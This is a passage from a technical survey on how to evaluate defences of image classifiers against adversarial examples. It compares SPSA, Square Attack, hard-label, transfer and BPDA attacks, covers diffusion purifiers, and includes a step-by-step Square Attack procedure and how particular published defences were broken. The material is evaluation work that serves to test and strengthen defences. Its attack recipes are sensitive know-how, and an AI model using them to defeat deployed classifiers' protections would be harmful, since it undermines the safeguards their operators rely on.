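$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi,$$

where $\hat y$ is the original probability vector and ξ limits the total change. A negative inner product would mean that following the reported gradient makes the true gap larger.

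The problem is circular, because the reported gradient depends on the altered probabilities that the defence must compute. Javeri and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the altered scores respond to each pixel in the same way as the original ones. They compute a target direction from the classifier's derivatives, then use a numerical optimiser to find probabilities whose reported gradient points that way. If the altered probabilities give a different top class, a final correction restores the original prediction. The procedure adds about 15% to the time it takes to classify an image.

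The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for an undefended ResNet-18 and for the same network with the defence. Some attacks were run with more than one type of perturbation limit. An ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, and BruSLeAttack changes only a small number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Gradient Confusion |
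|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.38 | 30.71 |
| Bandit, ℓ∞ | 98.03 | 28.12 |
| Sign, ℓ∞ | 98.97 | 14.53 |
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.76 | 4.15 |
| Bandit, ℓ2 | 82.68 | 0.94 |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.78 | 38.59 |

These are large reductions, and the network's accuracy on clean images didn't change. But 1,000 queries is a low limit for a robustness test, about 6% of what SPSA with 8,192 directions uses for a single step.

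Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on ImageNet, using a vision transformer. One applied EOT to Square Attack by averaging ten responses to each query, and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, Pendulum, is designed to reverse direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. Ordinary Square Attack with an ℓ∞ limit succeeded on 33.83% against the same network and defence. If the adaptive attacks used the same limit, both did worse than the attack they were meant to improve.

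The averaging attack had little chance of doing better because the defence is deterministic. Repeating a query ten times returns the same answer each time and uses up the query allowance. Javeri and colleagues themselves note that averaging reduces random variation but can't remove a consistent bias. This is a good reason to use a different adaptive attack.

They did not report any white-box attack or any hard-label attack, which uses only the predicted labels. Either would probably have succeeded, because the defence returns the classifier's original label for every input. Any image that fools the undefended classifier therefore also fools the defended one. The true adversarial risk is the same with and without the defence, and the entire improvement in the table is due to obscurity. A hard-label attack would receive the same responses from both classifiers, so it would succeed equally often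 against each.

The defence may still be useful to a company that sells access to a classifier and wants to make attacks more expensive. Javeri and colleagues claim robustness only against attackers who query the scores, and making their attacks more expensive is a real benefit. However, the defence also gives users less accurate probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, slightly more than the nominal limit of 0.5.

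Even against query-based attacks, the bias may not protect the model if the attacker has a larger query budget. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the reported gradient was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. On ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were around 50 degrees. Any direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient still lowers the true loss if the step is small enough. At 50 degrees, a step makes 64% as much progress as one along the true gradient. SPSA's own sampling error on a CIFAR-10 image is about 32 degrees with 8,192 directions, and the attack still works. However, SPSA's errors change at every step, while the defence's bias may persist. SPSA with thousands of samples per step would be an obvious next test.

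This failure is harder to recognise than noise. The gradient estimates agree with one another, few differences are zero, and the reported loss may even fall, but the classifier's real margin hardly changes. The evaluator should plot the real margin, computed from the scores before the defence alters them, alongside the reported one. If the defence never changes a label, the evaluator can attack the underlying classifier and submit the images to the complete system. The two systems give every image the same label, so this isn't a transfer attack.

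### Purifiers too slow to query

A gradient-free attack also fails if the evaluator can't run the defended model enough times. PixelDefend posed this problem in 2018, and so do its modern successors, diffusion-based purifiers such as DiffPure, because they take many denoising steps to clean a single image.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, report that one diffusion purifier takes more than 60 minutes to process 100 images on a single graphics card, or at least 36 seconds per image. At that speed, one step of SPSA with 8,192 directions takes almost seven days per image, and 100 steps take nearly two years. Even then, the gradient estimates for an ImageNet photograph would be poor, and the purifier's randomness would make them worse.

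Backpropagation takes far less computation. One gradient usually takes about as much as three or four evaluations, so averaging over 20 random draws takes the equivalent of perhaps 80, compared with 16,384 for a step of SPSA. But the gradient is hard to compute correctly. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack fails on these purifiers: gradients that vanish or explode over the many steps, the memory needed to store every step, and the randomness. Its attack works through the purification in segments and adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images off course.

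DiffPure's designers saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate steps by solving an equation backwards. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, object that the accuracy of the resulting gradient depends on the numerical solver, and they criticise the common assumption that BPDA is the strongest attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the simplest version of BPDA, which treats the purifier's output as equal to its input, works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression. It works much less well for diffusion models, which substantially change even clean images.

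Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the overestimates on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purify each adversarial image only once. They report that the robustness of diffusion purifiers collapses when the test accounts for randomness and repeated submissions. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect targets the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial outputs itself. This would contradict the assumption, made by the defence's supporters, that the diffusion model moves any image back towards natural ones.

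Other results support the same conclusion, though the settings differ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the evaluators controlled the randomness. In a small test by Räber and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Lee and Kim's own improved purifier to about 20%.

*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under an attack from *DiffBreak* that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. The attack limits perceptual difference rather than the change to each pixel, so its success doesn't refute a claim about robustness at 8/255. *TARO*'s own defence kept 90.1% accuracy under the same attack. Given the history of these purifiers, that figure needs independent testing with carefully checked gradients.

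### Telling masked robustness from real robustness

Räber and colleagues studied purifiers that compress and reconstruct each image before an ordinary classifier labels it, and that are fast enough to test thoroughly. Most are neural networks, and some generate realistic detail to replace what the compression removed. One network, CRDR, has a setting that controls how much detail it generates. Räber and colleagues attacked 50,000 ImageNet images in several ways, each using ten steps of PGD.

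The table shows accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 8/255. "Classifier only" means the attack ignored the purifier. In the last column, the attack ran the real purifier but took its gradients from a second network trained to imitate it.

| Purifier | No attack | Classifier only | Purifier's own gradients | Imitator's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 27.16 | 78.72 | 0.02 |
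| JPEG | 70.30 | 60.76 | 5.19 | 0.24 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.14 | 8.60 | 12.12 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 57.36 | 23.92 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior, a compression network that doesn't aim for realism, looked perfectly robust to PGD with full access to its gradients. An attacker who didn't know about the purifier did far better, and the imitator's gradients reduced accuracy to almost zero. Räber and colleagues then replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 78.74%, compared with 79.18% for the real gradients, so the real gradients were no more useful to PGD than random numbers.

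Repeating the attack with random gradients is a control that takes no more compute than the original attack and would suit any test of a purifier. If random gradients work as well as the computed ones, the attack's failure is no evidence of robustness.

CRDR's own gradients, by contrast, gave a stronger attack than the imitator's, as expected when gradients are informative. Räber and colleagues conclude that realistic reconstructions provide real robustness and that masking doesn't explain it. But the high-realism version's 24% accuracy was partly due to the short attack. On a subset of 5,000 images, accuracy fell from 24.36% with ten steps to 8.86% with 100 and 6.46% with 400, and it was still falling slowly at the end.

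Some of the advantage remained. At a budget of 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 19.22% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68%. The high-realism version was also more accurate without an attack, but it kept a larger share of that accuracy under attack, about 31% compared with 17%. Milder masking may explain part of the remaining advantage. Räber and colleagues found that the loss surface was much more jagged with either version than without a purifier, and that the imitator's gradients sometimes gave the stronger attack at 16/255.

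SPSA would have needed far more computation to reach the same conclusions. CRDR and the classifier together take about 2 seconds for 100 images, so 100 steps with 8,192 directions would take about nine hours per image. With the imitator, ten steps were enough to expose Hyperprior. Räber and colleagues also found that a defence that compresses each image repeatedly lost much of its apparent robustness when they crafted the attack on a version with fewer repetitions. The same approach could make it practical to attack a slow diffusion purifier, provided the evaluator checks the final images on the full version.

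Finite differences are still useful here for checking the gradient. The evaluator fixes the random seed, picks a random direction $v$, and compares the slope from backpropagation, $\nabla_x J(x)^\top v$, with the slope estimated from two evaluations, at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$. Ten directions take 20 evaluations, or about 12 minutes on the slow purifier. If the slopes disagree at a very small probe size, such as 0.0001, the gradient code is probably wrong or the purifier contains a step with no useful derivative. If they agree at that size but disagree at a probe size close to the perturbation budget, the gradient is correct but accurate only over too small a neighbourhood, and the attack needs a smoother substitute for it.

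## Choosing other attacks to run beside SPSA

SPSA and PGD both follow an estimate of the loss's slope, so a defence that spoils one estimate may spoil the other. An evaluator therefore learns more by adding attacks that fail for different reasons. The main candidates are Square Attack, which uses random search; hard-label attacks such as the Boundary Attack; transfer attacks; and PGD with a differentiable stand-in for the part of the defence that has no useful gradient.

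### Square Attack

*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, presents an attack that changes each pixel value by at most ε, without computing or estimating gradients.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move every colour channel up or down by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose up or down at random, and push every value in the square to that edge of the budget.
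3. Run the model. If the margin is lower than before, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Stop when the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area of the square eight times, starting after 10 queries and ending after 8,000. If the first square covers 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, its sides are 10 pixels long. They shrink to 4 pixels after 200 queries, and from the 4,000th query onwards the attack changes one pixel at a time.

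Square Attack gets past masked gradients because it makes large changes. With a budget of 8 levels, any value it changes jumps by 16, from one edge of the budget to the other. By comparison, SPSA's two measurements are only about 5 levels apart with a probe size of 0.01. Square Attack also uses only whether the margin rose or fell, so a steep but meaningless local slope can't mislead it.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer applies a small filter at every position in the image. A 3 × 3 filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square at 16 positions, but at only 14 inside a 4 × 9 rectangle and 10 inside a 3 × 12 strip, which have the same area. For a given number of changed pixels, a square can therefore disturb more of the first layer's outputs by the maximum amount than a longer rectangle can.

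A complete 10,000-query run of Square Attack uses fewer queries than one SPSA step with 8,192 directions. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of its kind.

Gradient masking can make Square Attack fail, although Andriushchenko and colleagues say that it doesn't affect the attack. If the scores don't change, no proposal improves the margin and the attack makes no progress. If the defence is random, the attack may record one lucky low margin and then reject real improvements that don't beat it. Their convergence proof doesn't rule out such failures, because it covers a variant of the attack on a smooth loss. Square Attack also failed to expose the weakness in MeanSparse described earlier.

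### Square Attack or SPSA?

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, ran both attacks on the same model. Their defence is a form of single-step adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

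| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.49% |
| SPSA, 100 iterations with 128 samples | 56.59% |
| Square Attack | 53.62% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 53.08% |
| GAMA-PGD, 100 steps | 47.76% |
| AutoAttack | 47.30% |

Square Attack beat SPSA by about three points, so the team used Square Attack alone to test the other models. SPSA might have done better with more samples, since the team used 128, a sixty-fourth as many as Uesato and colleagues. But even with 128 samples, SPSA took at least 12,800 evaluations per image, more than the 10,000 in the Square Attack schedule above.

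SPSA broke at most 72% as many images as AutoAttack did, and Square Attack 81%, so both missed many vulnerable images. On this model, a better loss mattered more than avoiding gradients. The largest improvement came from GAMA-PGD, a gradient-based attack that adds a term to the margin loss to reward moving the probabilities away from those of the clean image, and fades the term out over the first 25 steps.

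Results on MNIST show why AutoAttack includes Square Attack. AutoAttack's other three attacks all follow gradients. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, and the third, FAB, uses a linear approximation of the network to look for the smallest successful perturbation. If a model masks its gradients, all three may fail together. Sriramanan and colleagues tested six adversarially trained MNIST models with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and Square Attack reduced accuracy more than 500 steps of PGD did on every model, by between 0.8 and 11.7 points. The largest gap was on a model trained with single-step attacks from random starting points, which kept 91.37% accuracy under PGD and 87.27% under GAMA-PGD, but 79.66% under Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD was the stronger attack against a model trained the same way, with accuracy of 46.03% under PGD and 52.46% under Square Attack.

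Sriramanan and colleagues report that their defence kept 94.44% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, 92.20% under a 50-step PGD attack with a thousand restarts, and 91.03% under Square Attack. They cite the restart and Square Attack results as signs that gradient masking doesn't explain their model's robustness. But on MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy more than either PGD attack did, which suggests that masking explains a small part of the robustness.

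SPSA is now mainly a supplementary check. RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack, whose gradient-free member is Square Attack, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes adding a gradient-free attack to an ensemble as the standard remedy for gradient masking. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA in 2026 to check PGD results on kernel machines. An evaluator with little computing time should usually run Square Attack first. SPSA is still useful when the inputs aren't images, such as tables of measurements, where Square Attack's square patches have no meaning. SPSA also produces a gradient estimate that the evaluator can inspect, repeat and compare with the gradient from backpropagation.

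### Attacks that need only labels

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, which can be random noise. Each step tries a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image about the same, followed by a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise tries another direction. When the run ends, the evaluator checks whether the image is within the distance budget.

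The Boundary Attack uses only the model's predicted label, so it doesn't matter if the scores are saturated, rounded or, as in Javeri and colleagues' defence, deliberately false. However, it measures straight-line distance, so a test that limits the change to each pixel needs a hard-label attack designed for that limit, such as RayS.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) says that hard-label attacks can do as well as gradient-based attacks if they run until they converge. An attack that stops early leaves the image too far from the original, which makes the model look robust. Random defences also interfere with hard-label attacks, because the label of an image near the decision boundary changes from one query to the next. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) cites evidence that adding a little Gaussian noise to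 the input may be enough to stop query-based attacks.

### Transfer attacks and BPDA

A transfer attack avoids the defended model's loss surface by following gradients on a substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish two ways to train the substitute. The attacker can use the original training images and labels, in which case the substitute is trained without any information about the defence. Or the attacker can relabel the images with the defended model and train the substitute on those labels. The second substitute should resemble the defended model more closely, including its mistakes.

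Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences with several attacks, including black-box attacks that gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. They argue from such results that white-box robustness doesn't imply black-box robustness. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle only in wording, because a model that resists PGD has resisted just one white-box attack and could still fail against others.

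A failed transfer attack proves very little about robustness, although a successful one is good evidence of a weakness. In Sriramanan and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 model trained on single-step attacks kept 87.36% accuracy on PGD images transferred from an undefended ResNet-18, but only 33.16% under AutoAttack. An evaluator who relied on the transfer attack would have missed the model's vulnerability on more than half of the test images.

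Tramèr and colleagues (2020) explain that even two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside if training started from different random weights. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower. They work much better when the substitute network is nearly identical to the target but easier to attack, like the imitation networks that Räber and colleagues trained for image purifiers.

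Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA, which broke PixelDefend, as an instance of that idea. Suppose a defence purifies an image with $p$ before classifying it, and $s$ is the differentiable stand-in for $p$. The attack then uses the gradient

$$\nabla_x J(p(x)) \approx \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_u J(u)\Big|_{u = p(x)}.$$

With the simplest stand-in, $s(x) = x$, the first factor is the identity, and the attack uses the classifier's gradient at the purified image. BPDA takes far less compute than SPSA, but it needs a suitable stand-in. With a poor one, the attack fails without proving anything about the defence.

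| Attack | Access needed | Cost for one image | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Scores | 16,384 evaluations per step with 8,192 directions | Noisy or flat scores |
| Square Attack | Scores | Up to about 10,000 evaluations | Flat scores; lucky draws from a random defence |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Usually many more queries than score-based attacks | Labels that change at random |
| Transfer attack | A substitute, or data to train one | PGD on the substitute, after training it once | Differences between the two models |
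| PGD with BPDA | The whole model | One forward and one backward pass per step | A poor stand-in; local optima |

The evaluator should choose attacks based on how the defence might mislead them. If the defence puts a non-differentiable step in front of a normal classifier, the evaluator should use BPDA and Square Attack. If the scores look suspicious, the evaluator should use a hard-label attack. If the design suggests no particular problem, Square Attack is the addition to PGD that takes the least compute.

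### A network built to have no useful gradient

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to mask gradients. They asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated", which in this report's terms means they aimed for obscurity rather than a lower true risk.

Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The k-winners-take-all function instead keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. The strongest version keeps one value in ten.

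Suppose a layer produces the values 0.90, 0.50 and 0.51, and $k$ is 2. The function passes on 0.90, 0 and 0.51. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 0.52, the function passes on 0.90, 0.52 and 0. Two outputs jump by about half a unit, so the next layer receives a quite different input. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer such jumps lie so close together that almost any small change to the image crosses one. The jumps are much rarer when the weights change instead of the image, so the network can still learn.

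Xiao et al., who proposed the k-winners-take-all defence, acknowledged that BPDA had broken earlier defences, but knew of no smooth approximation of their network that the attack could use. Even if one existed, they argued, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the errors would build up.

One defence paper's main tests used several gradient-based attacks and transfer attacks from other networks. The transfer attacks did worse than the gradient-based ones, and the paper took this as a sign that its defence lacked a weakness common in earlier defences. But transfer attacks are a weak test, and the main tests included no attack that queried the defended network's scores directly.

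Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss jump up and down, with adversarial examples turning up seemingly by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction. It stayed almost level, jumped, and levelled off again, all within changes of about 0.1% to the input. A gradient describes only the level stretch where it is computed, so it gives no information about the next jump.

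Their final attack ran for 100 steps and averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, for a total of two million perturbed images per original. The perturbations had a standard deviation equal to the full budget of 8/255. They describe this as estimating gradients from finite differences over a wider region, much like NES.

The printed formula, however, averages the network's gradients at the perturbed points. The difference matters because that average would be zero on the staircase from the section on SPSA. The formula is probably a misprint, since it also divides by the size of the perturbations, which makes sense for finite differences but not for an average of gradients.

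The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with each activation function. The first two columns of figures come from Xiao and colleagues' strongest attack on each network.

| Training | ReLU, original attacks | k-winners-take-all, original attacks | k-winners-take-all, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The new activation function removed nearly all the protection from adversarial training, although it had appeared to add seven points. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples, and PGD couldn't find them reliably on this network, so the network never learned to resist them.

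SPSA with a wide probe would probably have worked as well.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The k-winners-take-all network was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. All had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all of their designers had tried adaptive attacks. The team reported every defence they selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived. But they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen aren't a random sample of published defences.

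Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The original evaluations had often taken an adaptive attack from an earlier paper and applied it to a defence with a different weakness. The team usually did better with simpler attacks aimed at the part of the defence that mattered.

Gradient-free attacks would have helped with only some of the thirteen defences. In the team's own classification, the choice or tuning of the optimiser mattered for five. The loss function mattered for seven, and a better optimiser doesn't help if it minimises the wrong quantity.

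One of the seven, *The Odds are Odd*, detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the image and measuring how the model's scores change. PGD produces images that the model classifies with unusual confidence, while attacks that minimise the change to the image produce ones unusually close to the decision boundary. The detector flags both kinds. *The Odds are Odd* claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

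Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its scores matched that image's. The resulting images had normal confidence and normal resistance to noise. The detector caught 17% of them in one configuration and 10% in another. When the team also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. SPSA with the original loss would have produced the same overconfident images as PGD.

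Another defence classified images with generative networks and random sampling. On MNIST, a few thousand random perturbations lowered its accuracy below 50%, much further than gradient attacks had. The random attack had mostly benefited from repeated attempts, because the classifier's scores varied so much between runs that it misclassified even unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time. This result can be mistaken for masked gradients, since a random attack outperforming gradient attacks is one of their classic signs. Before blaming masking, an evaluator should submit the clean image just as many times.

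A third defence applied an exponential to its outputs and then a logarithm. The two operations cancel mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradient unstable. Removing both was enough to break the defence without a gradient-free attack.

### Can software choose the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. AutoAttack's record partly supports this conclusion. Without any tuning, it showed that dozens of models were less robust than claimed, but an attack designed for Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed that AutoAttack had greatly overstated that defence's robustness.

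Some newer tools are designed to choose attacks as well as run them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a framework with more than 50 attacks. It first screens a model using little compute and checks for signs of masked gradients, then selects stronger attacks based on the earlier results. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for masking did have masked gradients. This figure shows how often a flag was correct, but it doesn't measure how many cases of masking the tool missed.

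The screening score also ranks models much as AutoAttack does, putting about nine in ten pairs in the same order. That helps save time, but because the tool was judged by its agreement with AutoAttack, it could also miss a defence that AutoAttack wrongly rates as robust. Talluri cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by correcting an imbalance between two parts of the loss. His paper is also a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet shown that the tool would break defences like the thirteen.

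Language-model agents are a better test of whether a defence is robust, because they can read its code and write a new attack for it. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified, exercise-like defences but only 13% of defences in researchers' original code. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of those in original code. The agents had particular trouble with the complexity of real code, such as its libraries and software versions.

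These figures weaken the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An agent that breaks even 13% of real defences has automated some adaptive attacks, and newer agents may do better than those tested in 2025. The narrower claim, that no fixed list of attacks is enough, has held up well. When an agent succeeds, anyone can check that the image is within the budget and that the model misclassifies it. An agent's failure to break a defence is no better evidence of robustness than a person's failure.

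Evaluations of language-model defences also depend on attack strength. In one case Talluri cites, a better attack objective raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

### Using the gradient to propose and the loss to decide

Running gradient-based and gradient-free attacks side by side takes more compute than running one, and neither attack uses the other's results. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* combines them in a single search, for attackers who can change only a few pixels but can set them to any value.

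The standard test for this kind of attack is an ensemble of three attacks. Two are versions of sPGD, which adapts PGD to choosing pixels. They follow the gradient and accept every step. The third, Sparse-RS, is a random search that extends Square Attack. It swaps pixels without using the gradient and keeps a swap only if the loss improves.

Gradients are less reliable here than in attacks that change every pixel slightly, because changing one pixel completely is a large move. If $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, and the attack adds that pixel with a change of $v$, the margin changes by an amount $\Delta m$ that satisfies

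$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of colour channels, $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the pixel changes, and $\langle g_i, v\rangle$ is the change in loss predicted from the gradient. If the loss curves sharply, the possible error exceeds the prediction, so there is no guarantee that changing the pixel will help.

The problem also appears in real networks. The correlation between the predicted and true change in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and it was negative on an undefended model and two models trained against sPGD.

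The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), therefore uses the gradient only to propose changes. At each step it removes some of the changed pixels and adds the same number of new ones. It chooses the new pixels partly at random, favouring those the gradient ranks highly. It follows the ranking more closely when removing pixels, because that ranking is often more reliable. The sign of the gradient sets each new pixel's colour. The attack then measures the true loss and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. It avoids proposing the same pixels again until it has accepted a swap.

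A simplified calculation in the paper shows how much it matters whether an attack accepts every step or keeps only improvements. Suppose the attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels and succeeds only if at least 10 of them are among 50 helpful pixels. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A blind search that keeps only improvements succeeds in about 300 steps.

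The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the tests. The sPGD column shows the better of its two versions, and the first two models are the ones trained against sPGD.

| Model and number of pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble of three | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES, 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT, 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
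| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained for ℓ2 robustness, 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

On the first two models, sPGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about 20 and 40 points. The random search corrected this, but it was almost ten points weaker than sPGD on the ImageNet model. GRS was stronger than both in all three cases. Across 18 main settings, it was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight and significantly weaker in one (the last row of the table). GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble.

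When GRS accepted every swap instead of only improvements, the model's accuracy under attack rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points in the five CIFAR-10 settings where this was tested. No other change to the attack had nearly as large an effect.

SPSA also accepts every step, so the same change might help it on a jagged loss. After each step, the attack would measure the margin and, if it had risen, return to the previous image and draw new directions. SPSA already uses 8,192 directions per step, so the extra evaluation adds almost no computation. But a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck in a local minimum, and on a random defence it needs several measurements to tell a real improvement from chance. The 2026 experiments cover only attacks on a few pixels, so they don't settle whether SPSA would benefit too. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Square Attack or SPSA when the evaluator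 has none.
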